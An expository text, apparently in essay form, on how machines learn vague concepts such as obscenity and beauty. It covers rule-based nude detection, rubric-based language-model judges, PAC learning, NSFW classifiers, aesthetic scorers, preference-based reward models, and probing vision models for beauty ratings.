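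In the second stage, the program traces edges within the skin and pairs those that run nearly parallel. A fairly straight strip of even width between two such edges is a possible body segment. Two segments can form a limb if they have similar widths, lie end to end and contain skin. Two limbs can form a "girdle" (hips or shoulders) if a line about twice as long as their width can join them. Two thighs can also combine with a trunk about twice as wide as either. Further rules reject arrangements that a skeleton could not produce or that would hide one part behind another. If any girdle or trunk-and-thighs group passes these rules, the program reports a naked person.

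Fleck and colleagues tried it on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 others. It flagged 72 of the first and 48 of the second. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really belong to the class, here 72 out of 120, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of the class that the program finds, here 72 out of 138, or 52 per cent. Forsyth and Fleck (1999), in *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes*, reported a larger test:

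| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudes | 241 | 324 | 565 |
| Other pictures | 182 | 4,107 | 4,289 |

Precision = 241 / (241 + 182) = 57 per cent

Recall = 241 / 565 = 43 per cent

Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common nudes are among the pictures. Nudes made up about 12 per cent of this test. In a collection of 10,000 pictures with only 100 nudes, the same program would flag about 43 nudes and 420 other pictures, and its precision would fall to 9 per cent. Forsyth and Fleck therefore also compared the two rates of flagging, 42.7 per cent of nudes against 4.2 per cent of other pictures, a ratio of about ten to one. Colour accounted for most of that ratio, since the skin filter alone reached seven to one and found 79 per cent of the nudes. Adding the limb rules improved the ratio modestly but lost nearly half of the nudes the filter had found.

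The program's false alarms came from things with the colour of skin and the outline of limbs, including wood, desert sand, bread and animal fur. It flagged 60 per cent of the pictures sampled from a stock-photography disc titled "Desserts", a higher rate than for nudes. It missed nudes seen from the side with their arms hanging down, close-ups without limbs, very small figures and figures with washed-out skin.

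A programmer can write more rules for these cases, and Forsyth and Fleck suggested several, but looser rules also produce more false positives. When the program counted a single limb as a person, recall rose to 55 per cent, and the share of other pictures flagged rose from 4.2 to 6.5 per cent. Some of the program's successes were also accidental. In certain nudes it flagged, the "limbs" it had assembled did not correspond to the person's actual limbs, so it agreed with people's judgment without any internal state that represented a body.

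Forsyth and Fleck set out to find nudes, which replaced obscenity with a different concept that a program could measure. Even a perfect nude detector would not detect obscenity. It would flag *Carnal Knowledge*, which the Supreme Court protected, and anatomical pictures in medical books, which the *Miller* majority gave as an example of material with serious value. It would also miss obscene stories, because it checks only pictures and the legal test also covers descriptions in words.

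### Asking experts for their rules

Fleck and colleagues could at least write their own rules. In the 1980s, the builders of expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying if–then rules, had to get theirs by interviewing specialists such as doctors. A specialist might state a sensible rule, reject the result when the program applied it to a real case, add an exception, and then do the same with the next case. Extracting the rules became the slowest and most expensive part of building a system. The method worked much better for tasks that people had already put into words, such as configuring computer equipment, than for recognizing a face.

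### Rules for a reader who fills in the gaps

Language models have made written rules useful again because they can apply vague ones. A developer can give a model a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a company's policy for its human moderators. If the policy allows nudity "for artistic or medical purposes", nobody has to translate "artistic" into hues and saturations. The word remains as vague as it was in *Miller*, and the model interprets it using what it learned from its training text, much as a juror uses what he learned from living in his town.

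*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a small result that suggests little of a typical rubric can be checked mechanically. Han and Kim split the rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogue into 75 criteria. A language model then tried to match each criterion to one of four simple programs, which checked for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and overlap with a source text. It found no match for any of the 75. A larger set of programs might have covered a few, but most of the criteria evidently need a reader to judge them.

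*ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested whether models read criteria as people do by comparing three language models with human annotators on 2,593 criteria for reports written by AI research tools. It measured agreement by macro F1, which calculates F1 = 2PR / (P + R) from precision P and recall R for each possible verdict and averages the results. The models scored 0.72 to 0.76 when the only possible verdicts were "met" and "not met", at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. When the annotators and models could also answer "partly met", the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the drop to the ambiguity of partial credit, but some of it comes from adding a third option, since random guessing between equally common answers would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

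Graders can disagree about whether a partly met criterion counts as met, even when the rubric does not mention partial fulfilment. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples, and language models used the same rubric. When the experts found that a criterion had not been met, the models agreed 89 to 98 per cent of the time. But the models also rejected work that the experts accepted, probably because they treated a partly met criterion as a failure.

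*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is more favourable. Three people and a language model scored the same submissions with the same rubrics, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. But the comparison favours the model, because the human figure is the average correlation between two single raters, while the model is correlated with the consensus of all three, which is easier to match. If two raters correlate at 0.5, a fourth person should correlate with the average of three at about 0.61, so a model that reached 0.5 would equal the human figure but be a noticeably worse judge than that fourth person.

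Clarifying vague criteria can make language models agree more with each other without detectably bringing them closer to human experts. Han and Kim took a panel of five models from three companies, found the clauses on which the models disagreed most, and had another model rewrite only those. On 320 news summaries, agreement within the panel rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of judges. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses had almost no such effect, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the estimate was −0.007, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

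Han and Kim also describe earlier work in which representative examples tended to improve agreement between models and people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. If that pattern holds, adding examples is one of the better ways to improve a written rule, and it is already a step towards teaching by example.

Models are also worse at writing criteria than at applying them. *RubricBench* (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers, using either their own rubrics or ones written by people. The models did worse with their own rubrics, and letting them compute for longer did not close the gap. Similarly, the specialists behind the expert systems judged cases better than they stated rules.

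### Checklists against overall judgement

The strongest recent evidence that experts judge quality better by recognising it than by applying rules comes from lawyers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys then gave 1,539 scores using rubrics and made 1,530 choices between pairs of answers. The choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores.

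The gap is very large, but the attorneys who used rubrics also scored answers one at a time, while the others compared two answers and gave an overall preference. Comparing may be easier than scoring, whatever criteria the judge uses. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of the field, cites a test on American law exams in which a model that compared answers using a rubric did as well as one that scored them one at a time with the rubric. The review also objects that *JudgmentBench* produced its quality levels by prompting, which made answers better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Also, nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand. So the result is evidence against scoring with those rubrics, but much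 less clearly against using criteria in general.

### What written rules are still good for

A preference between two answers also leaves out information that a student or defendant may need. According to the review of legal grading, it ranks an answer among others but gives no reasons, no feedback and no grade that still holds when the group changes. The best of ten bad essays wins every comparison, but a grader with a rubric can fail all ten. A student who thinks the grader overlooked a paragraph can also name the criterion and ask for another reading. The appeal in *Jenkins* worked similarly, because the Supreme Court could name what the test required and the film lacked.

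With written rules, people can also learn what is prohibited before they make a work. A director can read a list of prohibited acts and leave them out of the script, whereas a trained classifier needs a finished scene to judge. Vague wording such as "patently offensive" gives the director little guidance.

Consistency is a weaker argument for written rules when a language model applies them, because the model may score the same item differently each time. When Han and Kim ran the same judges repeatedly on the same items, one model hardly ever changed its scores, while another, GPT-6 Luna, had a disagreement of 0.246 between runs on the news summaries. Even with a fixed written rule, the builder still has to check that the verdicts are consistent.

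The remaining argument for written rules is economy. Han and Kim's 129,770 judgements cost $236.69, less than a fifth of a cent each, and changing a policy means editing the text rather than labelling a new set of cases. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati made a broader version of this argument in a 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM. He accepts that programs had to learn faces and voices from data, because nobody could state how to recognise them, but he complains that the field then began to treat everything this way. Companies turned their operating procedures into training data so that a model could relearn them, and researchers taught a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are short. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on finding out by watching.

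Kambhampati also thinks that refusing to give systems explicit knowledge makes them less safe and harder to challenge. For example, surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles misled a commercial melanoma detector, though any dermatologist could have said in advance that ink is not a symptom.

He admits that his employee would learn something by watching, because a company's practice may differ from its manual. The specialists interviewed for expert systems also described rules they did not quite follow. He therefore suggests starting with stated knowledge and refining it through learning. Language models now make the first step easy, since a builder can put the manual directly into the model's instructions. For obscenity, those instructions could include the list of acts, the exception for medical books and the community whose standards apply. They could also include the words "patently offensive",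 but the model would need to have learned elsewhere what people find offensive.

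## Learning the concept from examples and comparisons

A machine can learn a concept from examples without a definition, because it can check any candidate rule against judgments people have already made. It does not use their reasons, so people need not be able to explain how they judged.

### How many examples are enough

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave this idea a precise form in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). In his sense, a concept is learnable if some procedure can find, in reasonable time and from a reasonable number of examples, a rule that is very probably almost right. "Almost right" means the rule errs on at most a small share e of new cases. "Very probably" allows a small chance d that unrepresentative examples make the procedure fail.

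Suppose a vase is delicate exactly when it has every feature on some list, drawn from 100 features such as "slim" and "pale". Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. The learner starts with all 100 features and crosses off any that a delicate vase in the examples lacks. The remaining list agrees with every example.

That could be luck, but the chance of such luck is easy to limit. Take a bad rule, one that errs on more than a share e of vases. Its chance of agreeing with one random example is below 1 − e, and its chance of agreeing with all m examples is below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). With |H| candidate rules, the chance that any bad one agrees with all the examples is at most |H| exp(−em). This is no more than d as long as

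m ≥ (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d)).

With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, ln|H| is 69.3. If the learner may misclassify 5 per cent of vases and exceed that error rate 1 per cent of the time, ln(1/d) is 4.6, and the learner needs (69.3 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 1,480, examples. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14 examples, but halving the tolerated error doubles the total.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate rules is correct. If Sibley is right about delicacy, no list of features is correct, and the learner will eventually cross off so many that its list admits clumsy vases. When raters contradict one another, no rule can match every verdict either. A weaker version of the bound does not require a correct rule. With about 14,900 examples, it is 99 per cent likely that every candidate's error rate on the examples is within five percentage points of its true rate. The learner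 can then pick the best candidate, though even that one may make many errors.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, because the argument treats both as random draws from the same source. It does not cover a learner that has seen only museum vases and then has to classify vases in a garden centre.

The bound does not explain why large neural networks work. A network with ten million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, for which the formula gives about 4.4 billion examples. Networks of that size learn usefully from a few hundred thousand. The bound counts the possible rules, but it does not account for training reaching some of them far more easily than others, or for pretraining providing a good starting point. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can also memorise photographs with random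 labels, so a perfect fit to the training examples does not show that a network will do well on new cases. Researchers still only partly understand why the same networks do well on new cases when the labels are meaningful.

A builder can estimate a model's error rate without that explanation by testing the model on cases kept out of training. For one finished model, about 1,060 verdicts on such cases make it 99 per cent likely that the measured error rate is within five percentage points of the true one, however large the network is.

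### Yahoo's pornography classifier

In September 2016, Yahoo released open_nsfw, a network that scores pictures between 0 and 1 for being "not suitable for work" (The Register, 2016). Mahadeokar and Pesavento, the engineers who announced it, said that the definition of such material is subjective and that a picture may be objectionable in one setting and suitable in another. They therefore limited the model to pornographic images and left out violence, text, sketches and cartoons. Stewart had similarly narrowed obscenity to "hard-core pornography", and like him, the engineers did not define the narrower term.

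The model learned from labelled pictures instead of a definition. Its documentation, *open nsfw*, states that the images were "editorially labelled", presumably by Yahoo's staff. Yahoo released the model publicly but withheld the pictures and other details of the dataset, so outsiders cannot tell whose judgement the model reproduces or how well the labellers agreed.

The engineers started with a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. They replaced its 1,000-output last layer with a two-output layer and continued training on Yahoo's pictures, setting the new layer's learning rate to five times that of the others. When they compared several designs, the networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to be better at detecting pornography. Much of what the classifier relies on therefore came from learning to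 tell apart things like dogs and teapots.

According to the documentation, a picture that scores below 0.2 is probably safe and one that scores above 0.8 is probably pornographic. For scores in between, the documentation advises developers to collect test pictures, label them by their own definition of "safe", choose a cut-off that suits them, and use human moderators for borderline cases.

Yahoo no longer maintains the model, though *Open-NSFW 2* keeps it usable with current software. Later detectors use newer networks but much the same method. Falconsai's detector learned from about 80,000 private images in two classes, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used a detector from Freepik to check generated pictures. That detector learned from 100,000 images in four grades. Its labels were synthetic, which usually means that another model supplied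 them, so the detector probably learned from human judgments only indirectly, if at all.

A pretrained network can learn a narrow task from very few examples. *From Celebrities to Anyone* also trained a detector to tell original photographs from versions in which AI had removed the clothes. The detector learned from 164 images and made no mistakes on another 42. But a detector that errs 7 per cent of the time would still get all 42 right about one time in twenty.

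*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 1,054 pictures from the sexual category of a public test, which labels 683 of them unsafe. Calling every picture unsafe would be right 65 per cent of the time. Freepik's detector was right 77 per cent of the time, and the best classifier, made by Panchal and colleagues' own company, was right 80 per cent of the time. Falconsai's was right only about 59 per cent of the time because it missed more than 59 per cent of the unsafe pictures, though it was seldom wrong when it flagged one. Some of those misses may come from a narrower definition in its training labels, and might not count as misses under different labels.

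False alarms over objects such as piecrust are now rare. All the detectors wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of 11,685 photographs without people in them, whereas Fleck and Forsyth's earlier program flagged most of its sample of desserts.

General models can do this job without training on the labels. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe each of 800 photographs with one word from a list of five, such as "nude" or "normal". It labelled 96 per cent of them correctly, against 85.5 per cent for a network of the same family as Yahoo's. Small classifiers remain attractive because they are fast. In Panchal and colleagues' comparison, a large vision-language model matched the accuracy of the best classifier but took about four seconds per picture instead of 12 milliseconds. Speed matters for collections of millions of pictures, such as *MONET*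 (2026), which is meant for training image generators and was filtered with three detectors. One of the detectors gave raised scores to harmless nudes in paintings and sculpture.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how strongly a concept applies, so research on beauty mostly uses ratings. The standard collection is AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), which Naila Murray and two colleagues published in 2012. It holds about 255,000 photographs from nearly 900 contests on dpchallenge.com, a website for amateur photographers, and about 200 people scored each one from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that the scorers were judging entries on a set topic, such as skyscapes. An AVA score therefore measures photographers' opinions of a picture as a contest entry, which is not quite the same as its beauty.

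At Google, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained a network called NIMA on these votes. Earlier systems had mostly predicted a photograph's average score, or only whether that average was above or below 5. NIMA predicts what share of voters will choose each score. Talebi and Milanfar took a network already trained to recognize ImageNet's categories and gave it a new last layer with ten outputs, one per score, which always add up to 1.

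They also needed a measure of error that respects the order of the scores. Suppose every voter gives a photograph 5. Predicting that everyone will give it 6 is a much smaller mistake than predicting 10, but the usual measure for sorting things into classes treats the two alike. NIMA's training instead used a form of the earth mover's distance, which depends on how far the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones:

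distance = √( (1/10) Σ (P(k) − Q(k))² ).

Here P(k) is the share of real votes at or below score k, Q(k) is the predicted share, and the sum runs over the ten scores. If the network predicts 6, the two shares differ only at k = 5, and the distance is √0.1, or 0.32. If it predicts 10, they differ at five scores, and the distance is √0.5, or 0.71.

NIMA's predicted average scores correlated at 0.636 with the real averages on photographs kept out of training. A much higher correlation was possible, because averages over 200 voters have a reliability of 0.98 even if two voters' scores correlate at only 0.2. On that assumption, NIMA explained about 41 per cent of the explainable variance. It was much worse at predicting which photographs would divide people. The rank correlation between the predicted and real spread of votes was 0.218, so NIMA would be little help to a moderator looking for divisive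 pictures. However, predicting the whole distribution of votes did seem to improve the predicted averages. Talebi and Milanfar called the network and others like it "reasonable, though imperfect, proxies for human taste" in *Introducing NIMA* (2017).

Later systems do considerably better on AVA. *ArtiMuse* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.817 for Q-Align, a scorer built on a vision-language model, or roughly two-thirds of the explainable variance. But Q-Align's success depends partly on having trained on ratings from the group whose judgments it is predicting. On PARA, another set of photographs, its rank correlation is 0.913 after training on PARA and 0.694 after training only on AVA.

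Newer designs have made less difference elsewhere. In *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026), NIMA scores 0.875 on PARA and the best recent model scores 0.905. On BAID, a collection of artworks, the figures are 0.393 and 0.502, though BAID's artworks are rated by votes in themed contests, which may reflect popularity as much as beauty.

*From Concepts to Judgments* also tested how well qualities that people can name predict a rating. Its model predicted PARA ratings from a weighted sum of nine learned attributes, such as composition, light and colour, and scored 0.803. Adding a correction based on the rest of the network's activations raised the score to 0.877. On these photographs, named qualities alone therefore achieve most of the fuller model's performance, provided that a network has learned to recognise each quality from examples.

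AVA's photographers still influence a good deal of software. *AesDistill* (2026), a method for improving the colours of pictures, evaluates its results with twelve aesthetic scorers, at least seven of which, including NIMA, were trained on AVA. Those seven learned photographers' taste, and Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues (2026) found in *Projecting Beauty* that this taste transfers poorly to scanned buildings.

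### Learning from choices

Two raters who agree completely about which photograph is better may still give them different numbers, because one of them never goes above 7. Asking people to choose between two items avoids this. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two items have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is

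P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If two items have equal scores, people prefer each one 50 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scoring item 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent of the time.

To train a network on choices, a builder runs both items through it and compares their scores. Training is meant to reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 (−ln 0.73) if the network scores the preferred item 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 (−ln 0.27) if it scores that item 1 point lower. Each training step raises the score of the preferred item and lowers the other. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, so the choices that the network got wrong change it most.

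Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The formula also uses one scale for everybody, so it assigns the same gap of 1 whether each person chooses one painting over another 73 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent of people always choose it and the rest always choose the other.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, which a programmer normally has to write as a formula. A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to express in joint angles and speeds. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like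 a backflip. A separate neural network learned from these choices to assign a reward to every moment of movement, so that the clip the person would probably choose had the higher total. The robot practised to increase this learned reward while the person continued to compare clips.

After about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. That worked too, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant. So a backflip could be specified by hand, and the person's choices mostly added what makes a flip look right.

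The second network was a reward model, which learns from human choices between outputs and then scores new ones. Developers of language models adopted the method on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a copy of the language model, modified to output a single number, learns to predict their choices using the loss above. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to give answers that score well, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour, because optimising too hard for a learned score can make the answers worse. A reward model can also pick the best of several drafts.

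Developers often reward correctness directly when a program can check the result, as with code or formal proofs. They need learned scores or a rubric for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which people recognise more easily than they define.

### Choices or ratings

A builder who needs new judgments can ask people to rate examples or to choose between pairs of them. The best direct comparison of the two methods is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Five experts for each of three kinds of painting rated brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality from 1 to 5, and also chose between pairs. Agreement between experts was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The advantage of choices tended to be larger for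 more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

The choices took more work, though, since the experts made 45,900 choices and gave only 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. They recommend using choices to determine the order and, to set the scale, a few ratings on which the experts agreed. Two different methods of combining the choices and ratings produced almost identical scores.

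*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) compares what models can learn from each kind. Five people had rated the study's 477 paintings, about half of them abstract, from 0 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked them. The simplest model was a weighted sum of eleven hand-made features, including brightness, symmetry and the density of straight edges. The alternative fed 2,048 activations from a network pretrained on ImageNet into a small additional network. Each model learned from about 140 paintings of one kind and predicted the ratings of the rest. The table shows the correlations between predicted and real ratings.

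| | Hand-made features, average rating | Network features, average rating | Network features, one person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Beauty, representational | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Liking, representational | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The network features did better throughout, but the gains varied widely. They more than doubled the correlation for the beauty of abstract paintings but added almost nothing for how much people liked them. Bethi and colleagues changed the features and the type of model together, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

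The last column shows how well a model trained on some of a person's ratings predicted that person's other ratings. Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individual taste is not feasible with data like theirs. The low figures could mean that 140 ratings are too few to learn a person's taste, or that people rate inconsistently. For the beauty of representational paintings, a model trained on the other four people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings slightly better than one trained on that person's own (0.39 against 0.34). That makes sense if people share some taste and a single person's ratings contain a lot of error.

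Bethi and colleagues trained the comparison version of their model by turning the ratings into pairs and telling it only which painting in each pair had the higher rating. They used a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the model scores the higher-rated painting at least 1 point above the other, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With ten pairs per painting, the model came within 5 to 10 per cent of the one trained on the ratings for representational paintings, and did less well on abstract ones. Since nobody had compared the paintings directly, the experiment measures how much performance a model loses when it is given only the order of the ratings. It cannot show whether people's choices would have been more consistent than their ratings.

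Bethi and colleagues did collect some real choices in a small survey. The five people whose answers they kept took 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per rating. However, ten ratings can order up to 45 pairs of paintings, while ten comparisons order only ten pairs. If ten comparisons per painting replace five ratings, the estimated saving in time falls from 60 per cent to 21 per cent. These people also agreed with one another less when comparing abstract paintings than when rating them, the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' result. But each of the five made only five comparisons of abstract paintings, so this is weak evidence against a study with thousands of judgements.

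A model can also make the comparisons itself. Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compare paintings that no expert had labelled. It judged every pair among 50 of them and then compared each remaining painting with ten from that pool. They converted the results into scores and trained the same model on them. The average rank correlation between the model's direct ratings and the experts' scores rose from 0.504 before this training to 0.709 afterwards. The training included no human verdicts on the paintings, so the model had already learned most of what it needed to rank them as experts do during its earlier training.

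## Finding the concept in models that were never taught it

The model in Zhao and colleagues' study could rank Chinese paintings moderately well before it trained on any scores for them. General training evidently teaches a network something about beauty, or at least something correlated with it. To find out how much, researchers try to predict people's beauty ratings from the activations of networks that were never trained to judge beauty.

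### Probing 180 vision models

Conwell and colleagues did this with 180 vision models, 160 of which had learned from pictures without captions. The 900 OASIS photographs have average ratings of beauty, valence (how pleasant a picture feels) and arousal (how strongly it stirs the viewer), while the Vessel set has only beauty ratings.

Their tool was the linear probe, a simple weighted sum that tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information. If one layer outputs a₁, a₂, … for a picture, the probe predicts the picture's rating as

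w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c.

The network itself stays fixed, and the researchers adjust only the probe's weights and the constant c. Some layers have a huge number of outputs, so Conwell and colleagues compressed these to 5,830 numbers, using random combinations that roughly preserve how far apart the pictures are. That still leaves far more weights than pictures, and an unrestricted sum could match all 900 ratings by accident. They therefore used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that minimise

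Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ w²,

where λ sets the penalty for large weights. They fitted each probe on all the pictures except one, predicted the rating of the missing picture, and repeated this for every picture. A probe's score is the correlation between these predictions and people's average ratings, and a network's score is that of its best layer.

The table gives the averages for 72 networks that had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs.

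| | Beauty, OASIS | Valence, OASIS | Arousal, OASIS | Beauty, Vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with average rating | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Explainable variance explained | 57% | 45% | 51% | 61% |

On average, a network built to recognise objects explained about half of the explainable variance in how people felt about pictures. The best vision-only model, a newer design trained on 14 million images, explained 73 per cent. The best version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with their captions, explained 87 per cent. The figures that include the Vessel set are somewhat too high because Conwell and colleagues divide by the square of the reliability.

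### What the networks had to learn

A large network produces so many numbers for each picture that some of them might predict beauty even if the network had learned nothing. Conwell and colleagues checked this by comparing each of the 72 networks with an untrained copy with random weights. No untrained copy beat its trained counterpart on any of the ratings, and the gaps were often very large.

Another possibility is that human labels taught the networks about emotionally charged categories, such as weapons and insects. Self-supervised networks learn without labels. One common method makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give the copies similar activations and other photographs different ones. The 22 self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet scored 0.688 on average, against 0.685 for networks trained with labels.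 The best self-supervised network, which had seen about a billion images, explained 69 per cent of the explainable variance. Its result did not differ statistically significantly from that of the best network trained with labels.

Self-supervised networks also help predict photographers' taste. Kovalenko and colleagues left one such network, DINOv3, unchanged and trained a small network on its activations to predict AVA scores. On photographs kept out of training, the predictions correlated at 0.757 with the actual average scores. That is higher than NIMA's correlation, though NIMA's was measured on a different selection of photographs.

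The deepest layers predicted ratings best. For beauty in the OASIS photographs, the best layer was on average 96 per cent of the way through the network, and the correlation typically rose by about 0.4 between the first layer and the last. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to objects and kinds of scene, so the ratings seem to depend more on what a picture shows than on simple visual statistics.

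A comparison of 24 networks from the Taskonomy project supports this. All had the same design and were trained on the same 4.5 million indoor scenes, but each learned a different task, such as finding edges or estimating depth. The two that learned to recognise objects and scenes came first and second for every rating.

### Where the probes fail

The probes did best on faces, where predicted and actual beauty ratings correlated at 0.88, and worst on art, at 0.45. Much of this gap probably arises because raters agree much less about art. The best CLIP model explained an estimated 92 per cent of the explainable variance in art ratings, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 64 to 120 per cent.

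Individual people's beauty ratings were much harder to predict than average ratings. When Conwell and colleagues fitted probes to each person's ratings separately, the correlations averaged 0.43 and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.67. People with typical taste were the easiest to predict. Each person had rated only about 225 photographs, which is not much for fitting thousands of weights, but everyone had rated about the same number, so the shortage cannot explain why predictability varied so much between people.

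The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of picture. A probe fitted to landscapes in one set predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other at about 0.46, but a probe fitted to faces predicted the beauty of the OASIS photographs at only 0.055. If the networks had one internal state for beauty, a probe fitted to faces might have detected it and predicted the beauty of lakes and animals too.

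Such a state may still exist despite this failure. Faces were one of five categories in a set of just over 500 pictures, and among faces alone, cues such as youth and smooth skin may predict beauty well enough that the probe can be fitted without anything more general. The result does show that an accurate probe for facial beauty can be useless for detecting beauty in other kinds of pictures.

### What pretraining could supply

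CLIP's advantage suggests that language helps, but CLIP also trained on 400 million pictures, far more than most of the other networks. Facebook's SLIP models allow a fairer comparison, because all nine trained on the same 15 million pictures and differ only in size and training method. Training on captions instead of self-supervision raised the explained share by 4 to 5 percentage points in two of the three sizes and made no clear difference in the third. Combining the two methods beat either one alone at every size. OpenAI's largest CLIP model was still 12 points ahead of the largest combined model, so the extra pictures probably matter too.

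Captions may also include judgments of beauty. Conwell and colleagues point out that a model that learns to match a picture with the words "a picture of a beautiful sunset" has in effect received a beauty rating. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot count such captions. Of the models in the study, CLIP is therefore the hardest to describe as never having been taught about beauty.

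A short description of a photograph can predict much of how beautiful people find it, even though people struggle to explain that judgement. In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) used captioning programs to describe each OASIS photograph, gave only the caption to a language model, and fitted probes to the model's activations. In their first version, the captions explained 39 per cent of the explainable variance in beauty, twice as much as a simple count of the words in them. Better captions and a better language model raised this to 60 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a CLIP model that processed the photographs. The remaining variance may depend on light and composition, or on details that the captions left out.

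Captions can't explain why networks trained without them succeed. One explanation is that the visual world has regularities that matter to people. A network that learns to tell lakes from rubbish heaps has learned a distinction that people's feelings also reflect. Conwell and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which people and networks both learn the structure of their surroundings from experience, and feeling guides that learning in people.

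The other explanation is that people had already selected the pictures. Photographers point their cameras at things they like, frame them carefully and upload the best results. A self-supervised network trained on these pictures gets no labels, but its training data still reflects the photographers' choices. It might, for example, learn what a carefully composed sunset looks like because the web contains so many.

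The Taskonomy networks come closest to separating the two explanations, because they trained on views of scanned building interiors that nobody had composed individually. They predicted ratings better than an untrained network but much worse than networks trained on ImageNet. Both explanations fit this result, because the scans lack photographers' choices but also lack mountains, animals and most other things outside buildings. Human taste also shapes the scans, since people furnish rooms to please themselves. A better test would train one network on photographs from the web and another on footage from cameras that nobody aims, with both covering the same variety of places. If the two networks predicted beauty equally well, selection by photographers would matter little.

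### Do models agree more about beautiful pictures?

Alexander Rusnak, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, has argued that beauty has an objective basis that networks can detect. His argument depends on a way of measuring whether two networks organise pictures similarly. The networks' activations are not directly comparable, because unit 12 in one has nothing to do with unit 12 in the other, but their lists of neighbours are. For each picture i in a collection, the researcher lists the k pictures with the most similar activations in the first network, A(i), and does the same for the second network, B(i). The alignment of the two networks is the average over all pictures of

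(number of pictures in both A(i) and B(i)) / k.

For example, if each network lists ten neighbours for a photograph of a vase and three pictures appear on both lists, that photograph scores 0.3. Two unrelated networks that each list k neighbours from a collection of n pictures would score k / (n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure to argue that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models when the language models processed captions and the vision models processed the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve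 many tasks, so networks that have to solve more tasks have fewer ways to differ. The title refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as a network receives only data.

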